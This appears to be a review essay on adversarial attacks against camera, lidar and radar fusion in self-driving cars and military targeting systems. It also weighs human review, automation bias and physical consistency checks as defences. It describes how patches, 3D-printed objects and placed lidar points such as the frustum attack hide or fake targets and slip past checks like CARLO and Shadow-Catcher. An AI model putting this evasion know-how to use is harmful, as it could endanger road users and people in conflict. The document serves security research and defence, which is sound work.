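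Lidar is the better of the two sensors for this task. One of the six models had an average precision of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 when trained with lidar alone and 0.227 with the camera alone. Its designers could have left out the camera and lost little accuracy, but including it meant that an attacker could hide a target that the lidar was still measuring correctly.

The design of the model also mattered. When the researchers put the patch on the road instead of on the target, four of the six models were almost unaffected. In the other two, average precision across the whole scene fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. Both merge camera and lidar features on a shared overhead map of the scene, although that alone may not explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues also photographed pedestrians with a printed patch and substituted the photographs into 30 recorded frames.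 The average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217, but only the camera input was tested physically, because the lidar data came from the original recording.

Radar differs from cameras more than lidar does, so combining radar with cameras might work better. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two models that detect objects and three that estimate distance. They disturbed one sensor at a time, applying blur or lens distortion to the camera images, or adding, removing or shifting radar points. Moderate motion blur cut the detection models' average precision by about a quarter and made one distance model's average error almost five times larger. The researchers hadn't optimised the blur against any model, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

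Radar attacks had much less effect. Deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered the detection models' scores by less than 3 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to how little the models depend on radar. That low dependence also means radar gives the models little protection. In designs of this kind, the camera usually proposes the objects and the radar only refines them, so the radar can't recover a vehicle that the camera has missed.

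Uneven dependence of this kind is common. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each sensor influences the final result in seven fusion systems. They attacked mainly one sensor at a time and recorded how much the system's confidence changed.

| System | Type of fusion | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
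| WBFusion | Late | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | Middle | 19% | 81% | not used |
| CRFNet | Middle | 77% | not used | 23% |
| Radarnet | Middle | not used | 90% | 10% |
| LFusion | Middle | 31% | not used | 69% |
| RRPN | Cascade | 1% | not used | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | Cascade | 72% | 19% | 9% |

Only the late-fusion system spread influence evenly across its sensors. RRPN uses both radar and a camera, but it relies mostly on the radar, so an attacker could focus on that.

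### One object against every sensor

Late fusion stops an error in one sensor from affecting the others, so an attacker has to fool each sensor separately. Cao and colleagues tried to fool both camera and lidar with a single object. They 3D-printed slightly misshapen versions of ordinary things, such as a traffic cone, and tested them against the camera and lidar models in Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, and against another widely used camera model. An attack succeeded only if both sensors' models missed the object, in which case no late-fusion rule could have recovered it.

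The attack succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of the 100 recorded road scenes used to test each combination of object and models. Random distortions of about the same size succeeded 8 percent of the time. Objects designed for one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75 percent of the time, although some of those pairs had a model in common. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

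The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 15 of 99. The researchers tested the camera and lidar together only on a model road about one-seventh of full size, where both sensors missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions. They didn't test learned fusion.

Zhu and colleagues added radar and drove a full-size test car towards a sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. Without an attack, the lidar, camera and radar detected the sedan in 97, 99 and 100 percent of frames. With two small objects placed near the sedan, the rates fell to 4, 7 and 0 percent, and all three sensors missed it in 90 percent of frames. Mounting the objects on the sedan worked about as well. In simulated tests on 100 recorded scenes, all three sensors missed the target 94 percent of the time. Six systems with middle or cascaded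 fusion detected it at most 10 percent of the time.

If the sensors' errors were independent, the chance of all three missing would be the product of their separate miss rates in the road test. That product is 0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00, or 0.89, almost exactly the 90 percent that the researchers measured. Once the objects were in place, then, the sensors' remaining errors were about as independent as the argument requires, but this didn't help because each sensor was already failing nearly every time. Combining three independent sensors gives good protection when each misses one target in five, but a single cheap object that makes each of them miss nineteen in twenty removes almost all of that protection.

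Occasional detections did not help the test car's software avoid a collision either. Driving systems ignore an object until they have detected it several times within a short period, which prevents needless braking. If a sensor system detects a hidden vehicle in 10 percent of frames, and each frame is independent, a rule that requires three detections in five frames will confirm the vehicle less than 1 percent of the time. When Zhu and colleagues fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated car hit the sedan in both scenes they tried.

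The radar in these tests used no learned model. It compared the strength of the echo with a threshold, and the objects defeated it by deflecting its waves away from the receiver, as stealth shaping does.

Both teams tested defences. Cao and colleagues lowered the success rate of their attack to 66 percent by smoothing the sensor data, and to 69 percent by retraining one of the camera models on attacked examples. Zhu and colleagues roughly halved the success rate of their attack, to 50 percent, by retraining the system to be less sensitive to objects in the positions the attack uses. These reductions are useful, but the attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the defence, and Cao and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have already defeated smoothing in other settings.

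### Creating a target that isn't there

To fool a system that combines sensors, a decoy must produce matching false readings in them. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attack that makes the same false car or pedestrian appear at the same place in camera and lidar data. They inserted the false object into data from 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted it in 342 (85.5 percent). The attack succeeded 88 percent of the time with false cars and 83 percent with false pedestrians.

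This is weak evidence about fusion. The detector the researchers name, PointPillars, is a lidar model. They describe it as part of an early-fusion system but report no test in which they deceived only one sensor, so the false camera image may have contributed nothing. The inserted objects were also modelled on real ones from the same collection of drives, and a working detector should report objects that look like cars.

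The experiment also left out the hardest part, producing both signals in the real world. The lidar used for those recordings completes a scan every tenth of a second. An attacker would have to project a false image and inject false laser returns during the same scan, make them line up from the moving car's point of view, and keep adjusting both. Khan and Hasan left the hardware for future work. Until someone builds it, coordinated false targets remain a less proven threat than objects that hide something.

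### From 30 metres to 10 kilometres

The review by Khan and colleagues covers 48 studies of attacks on cars, only a few of which target sensor fusion. It leaves out drones because their surroundings and sensors are so different from those of cars. Military systems differ from cars in these ways and others, and some of the differences help the defender.

Distance is the most obvious obstacle for an attacker trying to fool a camera. At 10 kilometres, an object would have to be about 170 metres wide to look the same size to the camera as a half-metre object at 30 metres. RAND's patches on a Jeep failed at little more than 30 metres. Distance can help the attacker against radar, though, because even a modest cut in radar cross-section can hide a target near the limit of the radar's range.

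Viewing angle may matter more. In both studies that used a single kind of object, the car approached along a road and its sensors viewed the target from nearly the same direction throughout. Cao and colleagues varied the sideways position by no more than 10 centimetres in their main test of robustness. Zhu and colleagues found that their attack worked equally well when they drove to the left or right of the sedan as when they drove straight behind it, but they didn't test views from the side or from above. A military system could combine a drone overhead with a ground sensor a kilometre to one side. Cao and colleagues suggest a small version of this defence, with extra cameras and lidars mounted at different points on the car, but haven't tested it.

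Military sensors can also differ more in their physics. A camera and a typical car lidar both use light with wavelengths of around a thousandth of a millimetre or less, so smoke, dust or a tarpaulin can block both. An imaging radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength can image through all three, and a receiver that picks up radio transmissions needs no view of the target. An attacker who wants to fool all of these sensors has to control the target's appearance, radar echo and transmissions together, which is much harder than printing a cone. However, armies have long used camouflage nets that reduce a vehicle's visible, infrared and radar signatures at once, and using them requires no knowledge of the defender's models.

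Sensors on separate platforms are harder to combine. A car's camera and lidar record the same moment, so the software can require a close match. If a radar image is ten minutes older than a drone's video, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour could have moved more than 6 kilometres. The system therefore has to tolerate large disagreements between sensors, so someone planting decoys no longer needs to make a false radar target and a false visual target appear at the same instant or in exactly the same place.

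Cao and Zhu also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the target system, which is reasonable for a car that anyone can buy or software that anyone can download. A military opponent might have to work from captured equipment or a substitute model. That would probably lower the success rates, but nobody has published a comparable test on a fused military system, so the size of the drop is unknown.

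### Independence in multistatic radar and in fused models

Multistatic radar also combines data, but its receivers are independent because they are in different places. An attacker can't remove that independence by learning more about the defender's software.

Learned models have no equivalent constraint. Hiding a vehicle from a camera model doesn't make it more visible to a lidar model, so an attacker can search for a shape that defeats both. If engineers train the models together, the attacker may need to disturb only one sensor. Training them separately keeps a disturbance to one sensor from affecting the other model, although an attack designed for one model can still work on another.

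The radar part of the test by Zhu and colleagues shows how the two ideas could work together. The objects hid the sedan by deflecting radar waves away from a receiver beside the transmitter. A second receiver to one side might have detected the deflected waves, and an attacker who turned the objects to avoid one receiver would risk exposing them to another. The benefit comes from the receiver's position, so it would remain even if the attacker knew exactly how the system worked.

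Jointly trained fusion fails the first test for a way out, because existing attacks remain mostly effective. A camera patch still hid targets from all six models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Late fusion does better, because a flat pattern that affects only the camera can't change the lidar's output. Attackers then had to use solid objects, which took more than a change of settings, but they still searched for errors in the same basic way, with the second sensor added to the calculation.

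The cost comparison also favours the attacker on the road, where two small objects defeated a car with three kinds of sensor. In war it could favour the defender if the sensors are far apart and physically different, because the attacker would have to treat every vehicle to withstand inspection from many directions and in several bands. The defender would need extra platforms and data links that an opponent can jam, and would lose some accuracy by keeping the detectors separate. The defender would also still need a rule for combining the detectors' reports when they disagree. Checking whether the reports are physically consistent can catch some attacks, but researchers have already designed the frustum attack to pass a comparison between camera and lidar.

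## Whether human judgment provides a way out

If an opponent repaints its tanks from desert to woodland colours, a model trained only on desert tanks may miss them, but a soldier who sees the picture will still recognise a tank. Three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, give the repainting example and recommend keeping a human in the loop, where possible, as one protection against evasion attacks. The reasoning resembles the case for combining sensors. People and models fail on different inputs, so an opponent who has fooled the model still has to fool the person checking it.

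Human judgment provides a way out only if people's mistakes differ from the model's and the person checking the model forms their own opinion. Laboratory experiments give fairly good evidence that the mistakes differ, but the evidence that reviewers form their own opinions is much weaker.

### People and models looking at the same pictures

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that divided models hardened by adversarial training. For each picture, two models were both confident but chose different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit. Each of the four models matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, no better than chance. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other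 participants about 86 percent of the time.

Part of that gap follows from the design. The two models give opposite answers on every picture, so exactly one agrees with any given person, and the average for the four models must be about 50 percent. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. This gap is smaller, but people still agree with one another on many pictures where the models' answers differ from theirs.

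People can also notice tampering. Some attacks recolour parts of a photograph or redraw it with an image generator, and their designers often call the results imperceptible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate real and altered photographs on a five-point scale for signs of modification. They counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and altered photographs differed by no more than 0.2 points. All six attacks missed that threshold by a wide margin. However, the participants knew that some pictures had been altered and spent only about 20 minutes on the task. An analyst six hours into a shift, looking for vehicles rather than tampering, would probably notice less.

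A reviewer would be more useful still if they could predict the model's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, people picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time. Zhou and Firestone suggested that attacks that are visible and work on many models will tend to produce images that people also think resemble the false label.

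In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. When people chose among 48 labels, they matched the machine on only about 10 percent of images, against 2 percent by chance. Zhou and Firestone had reported that nearly 90 percent of participants beat chance, but a participant could do that by matching the machine on two images out of 48. For virtual objects that fool a model from several angles, which come closest to a physical attack, agreement was about 60 percent, against 50 by chance. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all roughly suited the picture, and agreement was only 28.5 percent, against 25 by chance.

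People are poor at predicting what a model will mistake something for. This mostly helps a reviewer, because it means the picture doesn't mislead them in the same way.

### Where the mistakes overlap

People and models share some weaknesses, most visibly when people have very little time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. The participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some pictures to fool ten models at once, blurring the models' input to imitate the human eye. As a control, they added the same alteration upside down, which kept its strength but broke its match with the picture. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right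 way up. Elsayed and colleagues add that people with unlimited time generally still named the pictures correctly.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the increase in mistakes was 4 to 9 percentage points. Its first experiment has the same design and number of participants as the 2018 experiment and probably uses the same data, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

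Their later experiments had no time limit and about 390 participants each. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for instance, and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat. When the alteration shifted brightness values by at most 2 steps out of 256, people chose the version that the attack favoured 52 percent of the time. A model that the researchers hadn't used to design the attack chose it 85.3 percent of the time. When people were shown a single picture, they rarely misnamed it, even with shifts of up to 16 steps. The alterations do influence people as well as models, but their effect on people is much too weak to hide a tank from someone looking for one.

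The effect on people is stronger when robust models guide the attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered pictures for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. At the largest alteration tested in the main range, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen animal 60 percent of the time, against 11 percent by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary model had almost no effect.

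The alterations were small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, but large by the standards of most attacks. The largest, if spread evenly over the picture, would change each pixel by about 20 brightness steps out of 255, whereas the usual robustness benchmarks allow 4 or 8. It is also debatable whether such an attack fools anyone. If nearly everybody who looks at an altered picture of a dog sees a cat, it has arguably become a picture of a cat, and an opponent who could do the same to a real vehicle would have disguised it well.

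The result still matters for the defender because adversarial training appears to make a model's weaknesses more like a person's, so a model that is harder to fool may leave less for a human reviewer to catch. The overlap is far from complete, since people and robust models disagreed in the 2026 experiment.

### Camouflage for detectors and people

An opponent who expects a human check will try to design patterns that pass it. In 2026 two groups published camouflage with this aim.

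Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image-editing model to repaint vehicles in photographs. The US Army's research laboratory paid for the work. The new paint matches either the vehicle's immediate surroundings or something common in the scene, such as trees, and also lowers a detector's confidence. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, paint that matched the immediate surroundings cut one detector's average precision from 98.3 to 18.3 on a scale of 100. Without the part of the calculation aimed at the detector, the score fell only to 92.4, so blending in, which is what would matter to a human observer, had little effect on the detector by itself.

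Participants chose which of three methods best matched the surroundings or the chosen reference. They preferred the new method 53 percent of the time for immediate surroundings and 85 percent for the broader scene. Because nobody had to find a vehicle, this test doesn't establish that the vehicles were hard to see. The physical test used small 3D-printed models with the pattern projected onto them.

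*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to hide a person from drone cameras, using standard military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. In digital tests, it evaded the detector it was designed against 93 percent of the time, but evaded one of seven other detectors only 40 percent of the time. The researchers also printed a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film someone wearing them. They aimed to deceive human observers too, but report no tests with people. Their evidence that the clothing looks natural is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64 to 75 percent when they included natural appearance in the calculation.

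The two studies show that an attacker can easily try to defeat both a detector and an attentive person with one pattern, by adding a term for natural appearance to the same search, but neither shows that such a pattern can succeed against both.

A second model would be cheaper than a human reviewer, but the evidence that it could replace one is mixed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested. Fang and colleagues asked general-purpose models that accept images whether the aerial photographs showed a vehicle. Camouflage lowered the models' accuracy from 96.3 percent to about 11 percent, although the researchers had designed it against other models.

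### Crews who trusted the machine

A reviewer who accepts whatever the machine reports adds nothing, even if their eyesight is good. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to machines automation bias, and the best-known military cases involve the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its software classifies radar tracks by rules that engineers wrote, and its crew can stop an engagement.

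On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the Patriot crew received no reply from the Tornado's identification equipment. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had no direct link to their battalion headquarters, so they lacked its wider view of the airspace. The ministry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

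On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system again misidentified an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

No opponent had tampered with either system, and deliberate deception would have made the crews' job harder. But we can't infer from two shootdowns how often crews correctly overruled the software, because there is no wreckage to investigate when a crew stops an engagement.

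Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that thorough training would help, while a short introductory course might make the bias worse. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and nobody was attacking the AI system.

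None of these studies put a trained reviewer in charge of a model under attack. The perception experiments tested people without a machine's advice, and Horowitz and Kahn tested people with advice that no opponent had corrupted. A simple calculation suggests how much the missing experiment matters. Suppose an attack fools the model 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer who looks at the picture without help misses the target 10 percent of the time. If the two judge independently, both fail 9 percent of the time. If the reviewer simply accepts the model's answer in half of all cases, both fail with probability

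0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.495

or about half the time. Deference does the same damage here as a shared weakness does in a set of sensors.

### How much one person can check

Even a sceptical reviewer has only so much time. If a system raises *A* alerts an hour, each takes *t* seconds to examine, and the reviewer spends a fraction *u* of the hour examining them, the share they can examine is

3,600*u* / (*A t*)

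up to a maximum of 100 percent. The table assumes that one reviewer spends 45 minutes of each hour on alerts.

| Alerts per hour | 5 seconds each | 15 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| 300 | 100% | 60% | 15% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 15% | 4% |

Examining 1,200 alerts an hour at 15 seconds each takes seven reviewers, and an opponent can use decoys to raise the number of alerts. Commanders can tell reviewers to look only at the alerts in which the model is most confident, but the model's confidence then determines what a person sees, so an attacker who lowers it evades both the model and the reviewers.

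Checking alerts is also the easier half of the problem. When an attack hides a vehicle from the model, the model raises no alert, and a person who reviews only alerts never sees the picture. To catch hidden vehicles, someone has to look at the images in which the model detected nothing, which is the work the model was meant to save. Suppose a drone photographs 100 square kilometres an hour, and a reviewer examines the pictures in squares 200 metres on a side, at 10 seconds each. Each hour of flight then produces 2,500 squares, which take about seven hours to review.

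Random checks are more practical. One reviewer could examine 5 percent of those squares in about 21 minutes. If they recognise four out of five hidden vehicles in the squares they check, they have only a 4 percent chance of finding any particular vehicle. But if the opponent has hidden 40 vehicles with the same pattern, each in a different square, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴⁰, or about 80 percent. The check rarely prevents a particular ambush, but it can show the defender within hours that the opponent has found a pattern that works. That shortens the delay in discovery that worried RAND's researchers.

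### Jammed links, short engagements and labels without pictures

A person who reviews targets far from the sensor depends on a data link, which an opponent can jam. The designers of an armed drone have to decide in advance what it does when the link is lost. If it turns back, the opponent can defeat it by jamming alone. If it carries on without approval, the opponent can jam the link and then show the model an adversarial pattern that the reviewer would have caught. A commander can limit the mission beforehand, for example by approving an area and a type of target, but this doesn't help the drone tell a real target from a false one.

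Weak jamming can also do damage by slowing the link. If it leaves a capacity of 10 kilobits per second, a 100-byte message with a label and a position takes less than a tenth of a second to send, while a 50-kilobyte picture of the object takes 40 seconds. Under pressure, the operators will be tempted to send only the short message.

A reviewer who sees only the label can check whether the report is plausible, such as whether a tank could be there, but not whether the object is a tank. The Patriot crews worked from symbols on a screen, and the symbol for a missile looks the same whether the radar is tracking a missile or a Tornado. Reviewers also need the original data in a form they can read. Almost anyone can check a photograph, but a radar image requires a trained analyst, and hardly anyone can judge a raw recording of radio pulses by eye.

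Some engagements are too short for a person to check the target. If a missile seeker has two seconds to choose a target, there is no time for an operator to receive a picture, examine it and reply. Ship and vehicle defences against incoming missiles have the same problem, and people control them by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode.

### Second channel or rubber stamp

Supporters of human control have good evidence that people see through many attacks that defeat models, while sceptics cite crews who had the authority to stop a mistake and didn't. These findings come largely from different conditions. A photo analyst who handles a few dozen alerts an hour, with the original images and several minutes for each decision, provides a real independent check on the model. A missile crew can hardly do the same with a minute to decide, a symbol to look at and orders to trust the software.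 The sceptics have the stronger case for air defence and for weapons that choose their own targets, because those jobs are automated for speed.

Where a reviewer has time and pictures, patterns that fool only machines lose most of their value. Older methods such as camouflage nets, smoke, dummy vehicles and false radio traffic remain useful because they work on human observers, and armies already have them. The Modern War Institute article describes Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton before the Normandy landings to deceive human analysts and mislead the Germans about where to defend.

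For the same reason, a human check rarely forces the opponent to change architecture. The opponent can bring out the nets, add natural colours to the pattern search or jam the link, probably with equipment or software it already has. The costs also tend to favour the opponent. Keeping seven reviewers on duty day and night takes about 30 people working 40-hour weeks, and a few hundred cheap decoys could double that number.

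Human review does best on how long its advantage lasts, because an attacker can copy a captured model and test millions of patterns on it overnight but can't do that with an analyst. However, the experiment with animal pictures showed that robust models are already a rough substitute for human vision. A closer substitute would let attackers run the same kind of search for patterns that fool people.

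## Whether non-learned components provide a way out

Attackers can search a learned model for errors because nobody, including its designers, knows in advance where all the errors are. Engineers can surround the model with components that don't learn from data and whose errors they can largely predict. A physical consistency check compares the model's output with how a real object of the identified kind would look to a sensor. A fixed rule limits what the system may do based on the model's output alone. A mathematical wrapper runs the model many times and guarantees that its answer won't change if the input changes only slightly.

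### A guarantee with a small radius

The best-known wrapper, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and reports the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the share of copies that get the winning label and *p*B the runner-up's share. The winning label stays the same as long as the total change to the image is smaller than the certified radius

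*R* = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)]

The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. Engineers estimate the two shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

It works because adding noise to the original image could also have produced most of the noisy copies of a slightly altered one. If the attacker changes the image by a total of *d*, the winner's share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ), and the runner-up's can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *d*/σ). These limits meet when *d* equals *R*.

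Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the model labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "truck" and 10 percent "car". Φ⁻¹ is then 1.28 for the truck and −1.28 for the car, so the radius is 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the guarantee covers a shift of only about a fifth of one brightness step out of 255 in each value. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes every value it covers by 0.3 has a Euclidean length of 10.4, or 32 times the radius. To cover that patch, σ would have to be more than 3 even if 99.9 percent of the copies agreed, and that much noise would obscure the image.

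*That Person Moves Like A Car* points out that a physical attack with such small changes would be nearly impossible to carry out. Other wrappers cover patches, but only up to a size the designer must assume in advance. None of them helps against a new object. If an opponent parks an inflatable tank in a field and the model calls it a tank, smoothing guarantees only that slightly different pictures of the inflatable would get the same label.

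### Rules that limit the damage

A fixed rule doesn't depend on recognising anything. A commander might allow an armed drone to attack only inside a marked area, and only objects that a radar has tracked for ten seconds. An attacker who completely controls the model's output still can't make the drone attack a building outside that area without also spoofing its navigation.

Such limits also restrict the system when the model is right. Suppose an air-defence battery has 24 interceptors and may fire four in ten minutes without approval. Decoys can then waste only four before a person steps in, but if ten real missiles arrive in those ten minutes, the battery needs permission to fire more than four interceptors at them. Rules can also fail without an attack, as when the Patriot's rules classified a British Tornado as a missile.

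Limits on firing don't help with targets that the model misses. A presence rule can catch these by raising an alarm when a radar tracks something that the camera model hasn't reported. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) assumes such a rule in a study of how ports can detect uncrewed attack boats. In digital tests, printed patterns on the hull hid a boat from the camera models in at most 29 percent of attempts, and a radar would still have tracked it. None of the 420 tested configurations made a model label an attack boat as harmless. A physical disguise can do that, though, and the rule then raises no alarm because the camera and the radar both report a boat.

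### Checking a report against physics

The simplest physical check is to calculate an object's width by multiplying its angular width by its distance. If a camera model identifies an object 10 milliradians wide as a tank and a radar measures its distance as 700 metres, the object is 7 metres across, about the length of a tank's hull. At 200 metres it would be only 2 metres across, and the model has probably mistaken a toy or a picture for a tank.

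A similar check applies to motion. An approaching object's image grows each second by a fraction equal to its closing speed divided by its distance, so a truck 500 metres away approaching at 10 metres per second should look 2 percent larger after one second. If the image grows that fast while the radar's Doppler measurement shows no closing speed, one of the two measurements is wrong.

Most of the published tests concern lidar. A solid object stops laser pulses and leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it, but a fake one may not. To create a fake object, an attacker picks up a car's lidar pulses and fires back others, timed to put false points wherever the attacker wants them. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) found that a little over 60 false points made three leading models report a nearby car at least 80 percent of the time.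 A real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points. The models had learned to recognise distant and half-hidden cars from a few points, and they reported a car from the same sparse pattern even at close range with nothing in the way.

The following check, a simplified version of one that Sun and colleagues designed, would catch this.

1. **The claim.** The model reports a car 7 metres ahead, on the strength of 200 lidar points, the most that attackers could reliably inject in 2020.
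2. **The expected size.** A car 1.8 metres wide should span about 15 degrees at that distance. The attack equipment could cover only 10 degrees, or 1.2 metres, so the report is already suspicious, but a car partly hidden behind another could also look this narrow.
3. **The expected returns.** In a widely used collection of recorded drives, cars between 5 and 10 metres away return 2,040 points on average. The lidar has recorded nothing closer in that direction that could hide part of the car, so about 1,840 pulses, or 90 percent, must have passed through the place where its bodywork should be.
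4. **The threshold.** Glass and gaps let some pulses through a real car. Suppose the designer allows up to 50 percent.
5. **The decision.** Since 90 percent is above the threshold, the system rejects the car.

The same calculation shows that the check fails for cars 20 to 25 metres away. Real cars at that distance return only 208 points on average, so the system would accept 200 false points there as a solid car.

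### Detection rates and false alarms

Sun and colleagues' full defence, CARLO, first does a quick count of the pulses that end up behind the reported car. In doubtful cases, it then divides the car's box into cells 25 centimetres wide and counts how many the pulses crossed. CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from about 80 to 5.5 percent. Retraining two of the models on attacked examples only lowered the rate from 84 to 70 percent for one and from 88 to 80 percent for the other, and it made both worse at detecting hard-to-see cars.

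*Shadow-Catcher*, by Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), works out where an object's shadow should be and scores the lidar points inside it, giving more weight to points near the middle and close to the object. It rejects any object whose score exceeds 0.2. Man and colleagues' PercepGuard checks whether an object's motion fits its label. A "person" who stays in the centre of the picture while the car drives at 40 miles per hour is probably a vehicle. Reifschneider's check applies the same idea to boats, using radar to measure motion.

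| Check | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | About 95% | At most 0.5% of the cars it rejected were real |
| Shadow-Catcher | 94% | 6.9% of real objects |
| PercepGuard | 99% or more, if the attacker doesn't know about it | 5% of real objects |
| Boat check | 93 to 94% of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots | 4.9% of ordinary approaches, 12.3% for recreational boats |

These rates make the defenses look better than they would be in use. Every scene in CARLO's tests contained a fake car. Where attacks are rare, a much larger share of the cars it rejects would be real. Shadow-Catcher's test scenes contained about five objects each, so a false-alarm rate of 6.9 percent means roughly one false alarm in every three scenes.

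PercepGuard is only partly an engineered check, because a small neural network judges the motion. When attackers knew about it and used the largest patch tested, its detection rate fell to 86 percent. Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed brought the rate back to 99 percent in simulation, but it fell to 73 percent when the attacker could falsify the camera, the speed sensor and the lidar together. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences and scored it 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that informed attackers need disturbances 30 times stronger to defeat a later design.

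Other attacks avoid the check by leaving the label unchanged. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts an object's reported position, so that the car mispredicts its path. PercepGuard detected it in 4 of 400 scenes. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella to fool drones that follow people. The pattern shrinks the drone's estimate of the person's size, so the drone flies closer to compensate, until somebody can catch it in a net. The researchers designed the estimate to shrink smoothly over time so that the attack would get past consistency checks.

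### The frustum attack

The most thorough test of these checks came a year after CARLO, in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The paper begins by confirming that combining sensors helps against careless attacks. False lidar points that matched nothing in the camera image fooled three of the fusion algorithms less than 5 percent of the time.

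They then placed the false points directly in front of or behind a real car. A single camera can't measure distance, so the car's outline in the image fits an object anywhere inside a frustum, a pyramid that widens away from the camera. False points inside the frustum match the image at any distance. In one example, 20 points placed 7 metres behind a car made the detector report the car at the false position, although the real car, 25 metres away, had returned 238 points.

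All eight algorithms tested were vulnerable, including five that combine camera and lidar. The researchers simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven of them. At distances of 15 to 40 metres, nearly every car had at least one combination of point count and position that created a false object. A single attempt would be less reliable than this suggests, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

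Between 92 and 100 percent of successful attacks also got past CARLO, and 58 to 91 percent got past Shadow-Catcher. The false car is placed behind a real one, which blocks most of the pulses that would otherwise pass through the false car, so it looks like an ordinary vehicle half hidden in traffic. Hallyburton and colleagues also found that Shadow-Catcher rejected 64 to 97 percent of real objects, far more than its designers had reported. They had to rebuild it themselves, but they point out that the designers had tested it using the true positions of objects, which a real system doesn't know, and had tuned its settings on the test data.

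A strict size check might catch some of these attacks. If a car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away appears to be 32 metres away, its image implies a width of 2.3 metres, which is suspicious. But a shift of only 3 metres implies a width of 2.0 metres, which is normal for a large car. A radar or a second camera to one side could measure the distance directly.

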